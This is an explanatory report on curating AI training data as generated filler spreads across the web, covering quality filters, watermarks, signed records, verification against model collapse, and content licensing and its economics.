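Filler that trains a model well may still be worth little to a curator, who can generate something similar for almost nothing. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens of rewritten text with about 14,700 hours of processor time. At 2 dollars an hour, that would cost roughly 30,000 dollars, or 6 cents per million tokens. A curator has no reason to pay more than that rate for a generated page without new information. But a curator cannot generate the roofer's price list or the results of a new experiment, so a page containing them may be worth more,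 whether a person or a model wrote the prose.

### How a quality filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper from Apple, describe a common type of quality filter:

1. The curator picks a reference set, a small collection of text that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or clear answers to questions.
2. They train a classifier, a simple program that learns to tell reference documents from random pages in the crawl. It gives each page a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the page is to belong to the reference set.
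3. They choose a cut-off and keep only the pages above it, for example the top 10%.

Other filters, like Meituan's, learn from a large model's grades instead of a reference set. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a filter on those grades. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, models trained on the smaller version scored 37%, compared with 33% for models trained on the same amount of text from the full version. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

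The best cut-off depends on what the model is for. In a longer online account of FineWeb, its developer Hugging Face reports that a cut-off above 3 improved results on knowledge and reasoning tests but significantly worsened them on two tests of common sense.

### Removing junk more than finding good text

Many developers assume that these filters work by finding pages that resemble the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues show that this is at most half of the explanation. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, a page's score is

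score = pR/(pR + pC),

where pR is how common that kind of page is in the reference set and pC is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose chemistry articles make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl, while news reports make up 10% of both. The chemistry articles score 0.95 and the news reports score 0.5, although the reference set contains five times as many news reports. The filter therefore selects pages that are unlike the bulk of the crawl as well as like the reference set.

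Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on pages selected from a web crawl with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on school science questions. But with most reference sets, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text. In two cases they did worse at this than a model trained on the whole crawl, so the selected pages had become less like the reference set.

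Another experiment tested whether training on the reference set itself would work better than training on filtered text, if the reference set were large enough. The researchers filtered the crawl down to its best 20%, which gave them a reference set with ample text for training. They then used this set to build a second filter and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the second filter's selection scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the new reference set.

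They conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text on a large scale. It works well against garbled pages and lists of keywords, but less well against fluent filler, which looks nothing like them.

### Whether filters favour generated pages

Generated prose easily passes filters that check a page's form. Three of FineWeb's own rules remove pages where few lines end in punctuation, many lines repeat, or most lines are very short. A chatbot's paragraphs rarely have any of these faults.

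Deduplication can miss filler too. FineWeb treats two documents as copies if their wording is at least about 75% similar, but a chatbot can write the same article a hundred times in different words. Catching those versions requires comparing their meaning, as the last step of the Meituan pipeline does. Unusual wording isn't a sign of quality either. When Penedo and colleagues took a 2013 crawl and removed every page that also appeared in later crawls, the remaining tenth contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists than the pages they had removed.

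Some classifiers learn from machine-written examples of good text. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, the DCLM classifier's good examples were generated instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and it learned to tell these from ordinary web pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus built with the same classifier and a second one whose good examples also included synthetic text.

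Suppose half of the reference set is in a chatbot's style, compared with 1% of the crawl used to train the classifier. If the classifier measured only style, the scoring formula would give pages in that style a score of 0.98. If the curator retrained it on a crawl where 24% of pages had the style, their score would fall to 0.68. An old classifier could therefore strongly favour generated pages in a new crawl, and retraining it would remove part of the bias.

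Even a moderate bias in the filter would change a corpus considerably. If 24% of pages are generated and the filter keeps them at twice the rate of human pages, generated pages make up 39% of what remains. If it keeps them at half the rate, they make up 14%. A curator could find out which case is closer by running a detector on the same crawl before and after filtering.

While building FineWeb, Hugging Face trained two models on each of 96 crawls and noticed that models trained on the last few crawls scored well. Its researchers wondered whether text from ChatGPT was part of the reason, so they counted phrases that it often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in each crawl. The count can at best show a correlation between the phrases and the scores. The good scores suggest that generated text was doing no great harm by early 2024, but there was much less of it then. If growth was steady,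 the estimates from Visokay and colleagues imply that it was on only about 7% of pages that spring.

More direct evidence comes from meaningless text that some website owners serve to unwanted crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such text through reproductions of public filtering pipelines. The pipelines removed most of it but let a small share through, and they found one page of it in the released FineWeb corpus. One page among billions does no harm. The more important finding is that the pipelines select documents by format without checking whether the content is correct.

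Filters also discard human writing. Penedo and colleagues found that their educational filter favoured subjects such as teaching and history over business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on the filtered pages were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, and worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. Such a filter could easily drop the roofer's price list and keep a chatbot's essay on the history of roofing.

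The benchmark gains from filtering may also be somewhat exaggerated. *Gaperon* hid 35 benchmark documents in a large collection and checked how highly four quality classifiers ranked them. It concluded that how developers train a classifier can strongly affect the risk of test questions ending up in a corpus. If a filter raises the share of leaked test questions, models trained on the filtered text will score better without being more capable.

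### When no filter beats every filter

If filters are biased and often miss filler, a curator might consider not filtering at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that using unfiltered text can work best when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce.

One study trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023. It compared the smallest sample, unfiltered, with five filtered versions of it, and repeated the text in training as many times as proved useful. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. But for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than any of the five filtered versions.

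The amount of text explains much of this result. The DCLM filter kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. A training run of 10 billion tokens would repeat those 14 million about 700 times, but the whole sample only 15 times. After hundreds of repeats, a model can learn less from another pass over a good page than from a mediocre page it hasn't been trained on.

Mohri and colleagues then added deliberate junk, either random strings of letters or real web pages with their words shuffled. Shuffled pages made the smallest models worse. At 330 million parameters, they eventually improved the model in every quantity tested except the largest, which was eight times the size of the original sample. Even with that much, the model was still improving when training ended. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something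 from it.

They explain the role of size with a simple model that can store only a fixed number of patterns. Its error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns it leaves out, plus unavoidable noise. Suppose good text contains patterns with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the model has room for two. It leaves out the weakest, so the error, ignoring the noise, is 1. If junk adds a pattern with strength 2.5, it displaces the pattern with strength 2, and the error on good text rises to 2² + 1² = 5. A model with room for four patterns stores them all, so the junk doesn't increase its error on good text.

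In other experiments, filtering still helped. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models on 172 billion tokens of web text and found that those trained on a filtered selection did significantly better on eight tasks than those trained on a random one. Nait Saada and colleagues also found gains, but they always kept enough text to avoid repetition. These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues. A developer with more text than they have the computing power to train on should pick the best of it, while one with computing power to spare gains more from keeping text that a filter would discard.

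Developers who draw on the whole of Common Crawl probably still get better models by filtering it. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens collected before 2023 would beat training on data from a standard filter only at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run in the estimates they cite, and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. Their estimate is a bold extrapolation, since their largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl.

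Their experiments provide little evidence about generated text because the crawls contained hardly any, and the researchers describe its effect as unclear. They also left out the later stages of training and some common model designs. A more basic limit is that their junk text was easy to recognize. A large model can learn that shuffled text follows different rules from ordinary text and keep the two apart. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements in normal prose to do harm, because a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it.

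They found little text of that kind in the old crawl. When GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, compared web pages with exam questions on astronomy, an average of 2.0 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. That balance could shift if filler contains more errors. A fluent page with a false claim is fully a lemon in Akerlof's sense, because the filter and the model have no obvious way to distinguish it from a good page.

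### The record of deployed models

AI companies have released much better models while generated text has spread across the web. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of hard questions from many disciplines. The best score at the time was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Visokay and colleagues estimate that, over much of that period, the share of crawled pages with generated text more than doubled.

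Tools account for some of the higher score, but such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with a general decline in models caused by generated text. The improvement doesn't show that generated text was harmless, because developers also used more computing power, better filters and new training methods. Suppose filler made the average token of web text 20% less useful. A developer could make up for this by training on 25% more tokens. The next model would still be better than the last, and the filler would only have made it more expensive to train.

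The exam also covers mostly established academic knowledge, whereas harm would probably appear first in small languages and in subjects with little older human writing, such as new software and local news. Generated text might also make models' writing less varied, which an exam with one correct answer per question does not measure. To check for such harm, a developer could train two otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text from a recent crawl, one with generated pages and one without, and compare them on those subjects and languages.

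## Marks of human origin and quality that a curator can check

Fluent prose used to be a modest sign of quality, because a person needed hours to write a coherent article. A language model can now write one for a fraction of a cent, so fluency is much weaker evidence of quality, and curators need marks that are still hard to imitate.

Under Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a mark is reliable only if it costs fakers more than they would gain from it and costs honest senders less. Suppose a publisher gains 5 per page if people believe its work is careful. If a mark costs a careful publisher 2 and a filler publisher 9, only the careful one will get it. If better software cuts the filler publisher's cost to 3, both will get it, and the mark will no longer distinguish them.

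How much publishers gain from faking a mark depends on who uses it. A curator who copies pages for free gives publishers nothing for passing a filter, so most filler sites have no reason to imitate a mark that only curators look for. Such a mark can be informative even if it is easy to fake. It becomes less informative if search engines start to reward it, or if a publisher wants chatbots to repeat its claims.

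### The date of the copy

The simplest evidence that a person wrote a page is a copy from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare such text to low-background steel in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*. After the first nuclear explosions in 1945, the air used in steelmaking left radioactive traces in the metal, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors needed older steel.

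Unlike steel, an old crawl doesn't run out, because any number of developers can train on it, but it does go out of date. If 5% of the statements about a subject become wrong each year, about 19% of those in a crawl from late 2022 will be wrong after four years. If the rate is 30%, as it might be for software, about 76% will be wrong.

A curator has to take the date from the archive rather than the page because, as Burden and colleagues note, people can easily change date stamps. A filler publisher can put "2019" above an article generated this morning, but cannot add that article to a crawl that Common Crawl released in 2019 and that many people have already downloaded. An archive's date therefore passes Spence's test almost perfectly.

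A curator can also compare pages in a new crawl with older crawls. If a page has the same wording as a copy from 2021, a person almost certainly wrote it, even if a detector flags it as AI-generated. An early date doesn't show that the text is good, though, because old crawls contain plenty of spam and machine translation.

Burden and colleagues worry that text from before 2022 gives established companies an advantage that newcomers cannot buy. The worry seems overstated for public web pages, because anyone can download Common Crawl's old archives. It is more convincing for the emails and messages that large platforms stored before 2022.

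### Trusted sites and links

For newer text, a curator can judge a page by its site's reputation, which is hard to fake. A newspaper that has earned its readers' trust over decades risks losing them if it passes off filler as reporting. Its reputation serves as a brand name, one of the remedies Akerlof lists.

But lists of trusted sites leave out a lot. People can vet only so many sites, and nearly half of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied bar Common Crawl's crawler. Lists also need upkeep, because someone can buy the domain of a trusted site that has closed and publish filler under its name.

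PageRank scores every domain from links, so nobody has to read the pages. Because generated text is less common on well-linked domains, a curator might keep only those. The table shows the estimated effect on the August 2026 crawl, based on figures from Visokay and colleagues.

| Domains kept | Share of pages kept | Generated share of those pages | Human pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tiers | 100% | 24% | 0% |
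| Four highest tiers | 29% | about 17% | about 68% |
| Top tier only | 3% | 12% | about 97% |

Filtering for human origin this way would discard a great many human pages. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of domains, including those of a Zurich city council, a Florida Elks Lodge and a financial planner in Argentina. Each page also gets its domain's score, so anything a user posts on a top-tier platform such as Vimeo is scored as well connected. By comparison, a detector that caught only half of the generated pages would reduce the generated share to 14% while losing 1% of the human ones.

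Links are also for sale, so filler publishers can buy a better score.

Link position is more useful when combined with a detector. Suppose a detector catches 72% of generated pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones on every kind of site. A flagged page is then 86% likely to be generated if it comes from the lowest tier, but only 68% likely if it comes from the top tier. A curator could reasonably require stronger evidence before dropping a page from a well-linked site.

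### How a watermark works

A company that runs a language model can mark text as the model generates it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens.

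Suppose two words fit equally well and the watermark favors only one, the "green" word. With a typical setting, the green word's chance of being chosen rises from 50% to 88%. If a "red" word, which the watermark doesn't favor, has a 99.9% chance because nothing else fits, its chance falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore builds up mostly where several words would fit, and is weak in predictable text such as computer code or a memorized quotation.

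Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. The test is

z = (G − γT)/√(γ(1 − γ)T),

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In one example, γ was a quarter and the passage had 36 tokens. A person who knew nothing about the lists would use about 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The passage had 28, so z was 7.3. The chance of this happening in human text is less than one in a billion.

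Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose treating a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which wrongly flags about three human texts in 100,000. In an experiment with 200-token passages, this threshold caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones. At that false-alarm rate, the test would wrongly flag about 28,500 of the August crawl's 0.95 billion human pages, compared with 43 million at Open Pangram's rate.

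SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini chatbot, avoids favouring some words over others on average. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities. In each round, the key and the four preceding tokens determine a new random score of 0 or 1 for each candidate, and the candidate with the higher score wins.

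Suppose two words are equally likely and the model draws two candidates for a single round. If one word scores 1 and the other scores 0, the higher-scoring word wins unless both draws produce the other word, so it has a 75% chance of being chosen. But the key is equally likely to give either word the higher score, so over many texts each still appears half the time. To detect the watermark, a program averages the scores of all the tokens in a text. The expected average is 0.5 for human text and higher for watermarked text.

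Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Checking for the watermark doesn't require running a language model, so it should cost a curator far less than a commercial detector. Dathathri and colleagues also report that the check works consistently across languages, which would help most in those where ordinary detectors are weak.

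### Text without a watermark

A watermark identifies only text from companies that use one. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking*, a comparison of seven AI developers, listed only Google as having released a text watermark. Anthropic has since added one to Claude models launched in the European Union from August 2, 2026, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, also outside Europe.

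According to a guide from Vappingo, a proofreading company, OpenAI watermarks some ChatGPT text, but the watermark is optional and off by default for customers who connect their own software to its models. If that is right, a publisher generating thousands of articles could leave them unwatermarked, since it would probably connect its own software.

Suppose 60% of generated pages come from watermarked models and the test detects 95% of those. Removing the detected pages would reduce the generated share of a crawl from 24% to 12%. But if search engines or curators penalized watermarked text, publishers of filler could switch to one of the many capable models that are free to download and can be run without a watermark. If the share of generated pages that come from watermarked models fell to 20%, the filter would reduce the generated share of the crawl only from 24% to 20%.

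Most people who kept using watermarked models would have nothing to hide. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could carry Claude's mark if Claude had merely tidied or translated it. A curator who dropped every marked page could therefore lose a roofer's price list and keep unmarked filler, so the filter would cause adverse selection among generated pages.

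Publishers can also remove a watermark by changing enough of the words. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in 2024 that its own unreleased method worked well despite small changes, but that translating the text or having another model rewrite it made evasion "trivial". Rewriting text with a model is also cheap for a filler publisher.

Curators also need the key, or access to a service that runs the test for them. Companies have a reason to keep their keys secret, because anyone who knows how the mark works can remove it more easily or add it to someone else's writing. But a developer can always test for its own mark, so it could at least keep unedited output from its previous models out of the next model's training data.

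### Signed records

Publishers can also attach a signed record of a text's origin. Records in the C2PA standard, which is used mainly for images and other media, include details such as which tool made a file and when. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character has changed, so a valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly that text.

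A signature doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. A newspaper and a filler site can both sign anything for almost nothing, so a signature by itself fails Spence's test. It helps only if the signer has a reputation to lose. For example, a curator could use it to confirm that an article on an unfamiliar site came from a well-known newspaper.

Signed records are also easy to lose. OpenAI warns that C2PA metadata can disappear when people upload or download an image, change its format or take a screenshot. Text loses its metadata more easily, because copying and pasting a paragraph normally leaves it behind. A curator who extracts an article's text from a web page also loses the metadata unless the software checks for a record first. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes Anthropic as using signed records for generated files and a watermark for the text itself.

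Human authors gain from keeping a record that their work is human, so records they volunteer are more promising than records of machine origin, which publishers of filler gain from removing. But while few authors sign their work, a curator who required a signature would exclude nearly all human writing.

### Weighting text by a detector's score

A curator who has only a detector can use its score to set how often a model trains on each text, rather than simply keeping or dropping the text. Drayson and colleagues tested this in a loop similar to that of Shumailov and colleagues, with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 256 tokens of each passage and had it write the next 256. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the results, and repeated the process for nine generations.

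When models were trained only on generated continuations, the damage depended heavily on how the words in those continuations were picked. Beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used in the best-known collapse experiment, raised GPT-2's perplexity from 29 to 78, while picking at random from the 50 most likely tokens raised it to 48. For SmolLM2, beam search raised perplexity from 13 to 89, while drawing words according to the model's unmodified probabilities raised it only to 15. These results support the suspicion that beam search caused much of the damage Shumailov and colleagues found.

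They then mixed human and generated text without telling the training program which was which. A detector gave each text a score q, from 0 for human to 1 for generated, and the program drew texts with weights proportional to

(1 − q)^b, where b was about 7.5.

A text scoring 0.1 had about 80 times the weight of one scoring 0.5, but the program drew no text more than ten times. The detector's AUROC was 0.986 on familiar kinds of text and 0.943 on new subjects and an unfamiliar model.

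Weighting prevented most of the decline. When one third of the training mixture was human text, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 31.8 after nine generations without weighting, but only to 29.7 with it. In a similar test, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 14.0 without weighting and to 13.5 with it. The gain is small in absolute terms because the human text in the mixture had already prevented most of the damage.

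When half of the mixture was human text, weighted training beat training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen generated text is useful. But they drew one and a half times as many texts as the mixture contained, so the weighted models seem to have trained on about three times as many examples as the human-only models, which may explain part of the gain.

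The detector's mistakes also affect the weights. The weights are so steep that a human page the detector scores at 0.5 almost disappears from training, so weighting does little to protect the bilingual writers whose work detectors often misjudge. Text from current chatbots is probably also harder to detect than text from GPT-2.

### Checking the content instead of its origin

A curator can directly check whether some kinds of text are correct by running a program against tests, having software check every step of a mathematical proof, or comparing a claim with a trusted source. Such checks are hard to cheat, because the only reliable way to pass thorough tests is to write a program that works, so it matters much less who or what wrote it.

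Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good such a check has to be. In their model, every question has two possible answers, and a generator gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share φ of the correct answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Among the answers it keeps, the correct ones are in the majority if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p must be below

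p* = φ/(φ + ψ).

With unlimited data, a model trained on the selected answers becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate p is below the threshold p*, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. Without any checking, p* is 0.5. If a verifier keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, p* rises to 0.75, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time can still be useful. This result requires that errors not outweigh the truth, so it is less reassuring about a popular myth that thousands of pages repeat.

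Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that computed eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its top-ranked answer was right about 20% of the time. When it generated 50 answers to each problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the model could not identify which. A new model trained on 10 million of these unchecked answers did worse than the original. With perfect checking, accuracy nearly doubled. A new model still beat the original when the verifier kept every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones.

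The choice of verifier also mattered for news summaries, which have no single correct answer. Feng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on an eighth of a large collection of articles with human summaries, then had it summarize the whole collection. They kept the eighth of its summaries that were closest in wording to the human ones. A model trained on those did better than one trained on all the human summaries. But when they used Llama 3 to choose the summaries, the result was about as good as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 was the better summarizer, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better judge. The successful check also needed a human summary of every article, which a curator of web pages would not have.

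*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that a model trained repeatedly on synthetic data that a verifier has approved ends up with the verifier's estimates. If the true value of some quantity is 100 and the verifier's estimate is 97, a model that starts at 90 will improve until it reaches 97, but one that starts at 99 will get worse.

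The researchers found a similar pattern with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, they kept the 10% of its new images that a verifier rated most realistic and retrained the generator on them. After 40 rounds, its distance from real images on a standard measure was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, quality fell sharply. But the best verifier was trained on those same 60,000 images, so the generator still benefited from them indirectly. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined.

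Stricter checking is not always better either. Sheen and Zhou (2026) find in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that even when a verifier measures errors exactly, a tighter error limit can produce a worse model if training updates only part of the model. One reason is that fewer examples pass the check. When the model's existing errors are large, the verifier also tends to pick cases the model already handles well, so the model learns less from them.

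A verifier with narrow knowledge can do more lasting harm. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that selection by such a verifier steadily reduces the variety of the data. A fact-checking program that covered only the best-documented subjects could have this effect on web text by rejecting true but unfamiliar claims.

### Text that nobody can check at scale

*SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on finding generated text in training data, notes that remedies for collapse require the developer to control the training loop, know which model generated the text, or have the right answers. A curator of web pages often has none of these advantages.

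A curator can check the height of a mountain against other sources, but not an account of a council meeting that only one local reporter attended. Agreement between pages can also be misleading, because a hundred generated articles may all repeat one mistake. For a page in a language with few speakers, there may be no trustworthy source to compare with.

Opinions, poems and personal memories have no correct answer to check against. A product review might have one, but the curator would have to know whether the reviewer ever used the product.

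Checking therefore works best for text that a developer could generate and verify without the web, such as solutions to programming exercises. The main reason to keep collecting human writing is to get new first-hand information, which is where checking works worst. A curator could phone the roofer to confirm the prices, but couldn't make such calls for a billion pages.

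## Paying for human text and requiring labels on generated text

A curator who can't check a local reporter's account of a council meeting can still pay the reporter for it, and stop paying if the accounts turn out to be bad. Payment could bring in first-hand writing, which automatic checks are worst at judging. But a price that falls with average quality can drive good sellers away, a danger that free copying avoided.

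Whether that happens depends on how the buyer pays. In the earlier example, a human page was worth 10 to a curator and cost 8 to produce, and filler cost 1. Suppose an AI developer buys from a newspaper under a yearly contract at 9.50 a page. The newspaper makes 1.50 a page from human text and would make 8.50 from filler, a gain of 7 from cheating for a year. If the developer finds out, the newspaper loses a contract worth 15 a page (1.50 a year at an interest rate of 10%). Cheating therefore loses money on average if the chance of discovery is above 7/15, or 47%, so the developer needs to check only a sample.

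This works only if the price is well above cost. At 8.50 a page, the future contract is worth 5, and the newspaper would gain by cheating even if discovery were certain. A buyer who offers everyone a flat rate per page has no future contract to withhold from sellers who cheat. That buyer pays Akerlof's pooled price and also rewards sellers for volume.

Contracts also have fixed costs. If negotiating with a source and checking its work costs 10,000 dollars, the cost per page is 10 cents for a newspaper with 100,000 pages and 200 dollars for a local historian with 50. So buyers may leave out small sites, however good they are.

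### Licences, and charges per crawl

AI companies sign direct licences mostly with large publishers and platforms. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports a multi-year agreement between Meta and the magazine group. Anthropic had long relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reports that it made its first such deal in November, with the Associated Press. Companies rarely publish the sums, but the forum site Reddit stated in its 2024 share prospectus that the data licences it had signed that January were worth 203 million dollars over two to three years.

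Rob Kelly has logged 99 of these deals, and The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming a smaller part of them. Some newer deals pay publishers for the use of their articles in chatbots' answers. Yahoo was the first company to take a collective licence of this kind, according to Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026). Payment depends on how much of a publisher's content the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. An article that only helps to check a fact might earn less.

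Paying by use is better than paying a flat rate per page, because a thousand filler articles that no chatbot uses earn nothing. But use measures demand for answers rather than value for training. A page in a small language might earn almost nothing, though a curator would find it hard to replace.

Cloudflare, the network company that blocks many AI crawlers by default, is trying to let sites of any size charge for access. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a service that lets owners set a price for any page or dataset. Buyers pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. The service was still in a closed trial in October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026).

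A crawler charged per request is like Akerlof's buyer, because it pays before it can read the page. At one cent a page, a crawl as large as Common Crawl's in August would cost about 21 million dollars. If one page in 29 survived filtering, the curator would pay 29 cents for each page kept. A publisher who generates filler pages for a fraction of a cent each would make a profit the first time a crawler fetched them. A careful buyer would therefore sample a few pages from each site and return only to the good sites. Honest small sites would not earn much. If three companies each fetched all of a 200-page site once a month, its owner would get 72 dollars a year.

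Under a second Cloudflare service, described in *Pay Per Use* (Cloudflare, 2026), AI companies report when they have used a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and passes the money on to the publisher. Here the seller is the one who lacks information, since only the AI company knows how often it used the content. Buyers also seem willing to pay for freshness, which old crawls can't offer. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed.

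Standard terms would reduce the cost of making deals with small sites. Really Simple Licensing, a format introduced in 2025, lets a site add machine-readable terms, such as a fee per crawl, to its robots.txt file. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a group of publishers seeking common standards for licences. A local historian could copy such terms for free but would still have to make a crawler obey them. Large publishers can go to court, and Tobitt's running list, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), includes new cases against Anthropic and the software company Brave.

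### Buying old books

AI companies also buy printed books in bulk. Court records showed that Anthropic bought millions of them, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away, according to Sataua (2026), *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*. The cost was tens of millions of dollars in a year, according to TMTPost's Chinese report *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026). A federal judge ruled that training on legally purchased books was fair use. Anthropic separately agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

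Amazon does the same. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reports that a bookseller hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books. The device led to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut up and scan books. Anthropic told *Fortune* that it does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

Old books appeal to AI developers partly because they predate generated text. ISBNdb, a company with a large database of books, advertised bulk purchasing for AI developers and, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, presented printed books as free of generated text. After several reports described ISBNdb as a supplier, the company wrote on its website that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the offer had been a test of market interest, according to 404 Media.

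A company emailed the Dutch bookseller Pieter de Vries a list of 3,001 titles, most of them from 2020 and 2021. A buyer who wanted the newest text from before ChatGPT might choose those years. But the email didn't mention AI, and the company didn't answer Fortune's questions.

A print date is good evidence that a person wrote the text, and academic publishers have also checked the content to some degree. Buying second-hand books therefore helps a curator find good old text, but the money goes to the bookseller rather than the author, so it doesn't fund or encourage new writing.

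### How a single buyer discourages original work

*Market Design for AI* asks what happens if AI companies have to pay for everything they train on. In its model, each creator tries to describe the same truth, X. Creator i produces

s_i = X + ε_i + β_i η.

Here ε_i is the creator's own error, which shrinks with effort, and η is an error that creators share, such as a common prejudice or a cliché. The number β_i measures how much of the shared error the creator repeats. It is close to zero for an original creator and large for an imitator.

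Effort h reduces the variance of the creator's own error to 1/h and costs the creator (c/2)h². A single AI company offers each creator a price p per unit of effort, and the creator supplies p/c units. The company combines all the work into one estimate of X and earns income equal to the precision of that estimate.

Each unit of effort by a fully original creator adds 1 to that income. If c is 0.1, the best effort for society is 10 units, where another unit would cost as much as it is worth. The company would have to pay 1 per unit to get that much, which would leave it no profit. It makes its highest possible profit, 2.50, by paying 0.50 per unit, and at that price the creator supplies 5 units, half the best effort.

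An imitator's effort falls by less. Much of an imitator's work repeats what others supply, so even the best outcome requires little of it. If the company buys less from all the imitators, the next unit quickly becomes more valuable, which limits how far the company can profitably cut. With many identical imitators, the value of another unit is roughly inversely proportional to the square of total effort, and each imitator makes about 79% (the cube root of one half) of the effort it would make in the best outcome.

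The paper calls this gap the originality penalty. Pay for original work falls further short of what would bring out the best effort, though original work doesn't necessarily get a lower price per unit. The company's market power causes the gap. The January draft of *Market Design for AI* attributed it to the overlap between creators, but the July version shows that overlap only determines who bears the shortfall.

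Free use leads to even worse results in the model, because nobody makes any effort when the price is zero, though writers on the web have other reasons to publish. Strong property rights don't solve the problem either, because a powerful buyer can still offer the owner of an article too little for it.

### A pooled price for original and imitative work

The second part of *Market Design for AI* comes closer to Akerlof. The company now pays one price to all creators because it cannot easily verify who is original. As imitative text piles up, more of it adds almost nothing. In the limit, the price cannot exceed

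1/(1 + N_C/N_O),

where N_C is the number of imitators and N_O the number of original creators. With nine imitators for every original creator, that is 0.10. The formula is Akerlof's pooled price when a good item is worth 1 and a lemon is worth nothing. Raising the price doesn't help much, because the paper assumes that AI tools let imitators expand their output faster than original creators can.

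If 0.10 is less than original creators can earn elsewhere, they leave, and more imitative text can't make up for the loss of their work. If the model's three remaining parameters all equal 1, an unlimited stock of imitative text gives a precision of 0.62, while a single unit of original text gives 1. Better AI also makes imitators rely on it more, which increases the error they share.

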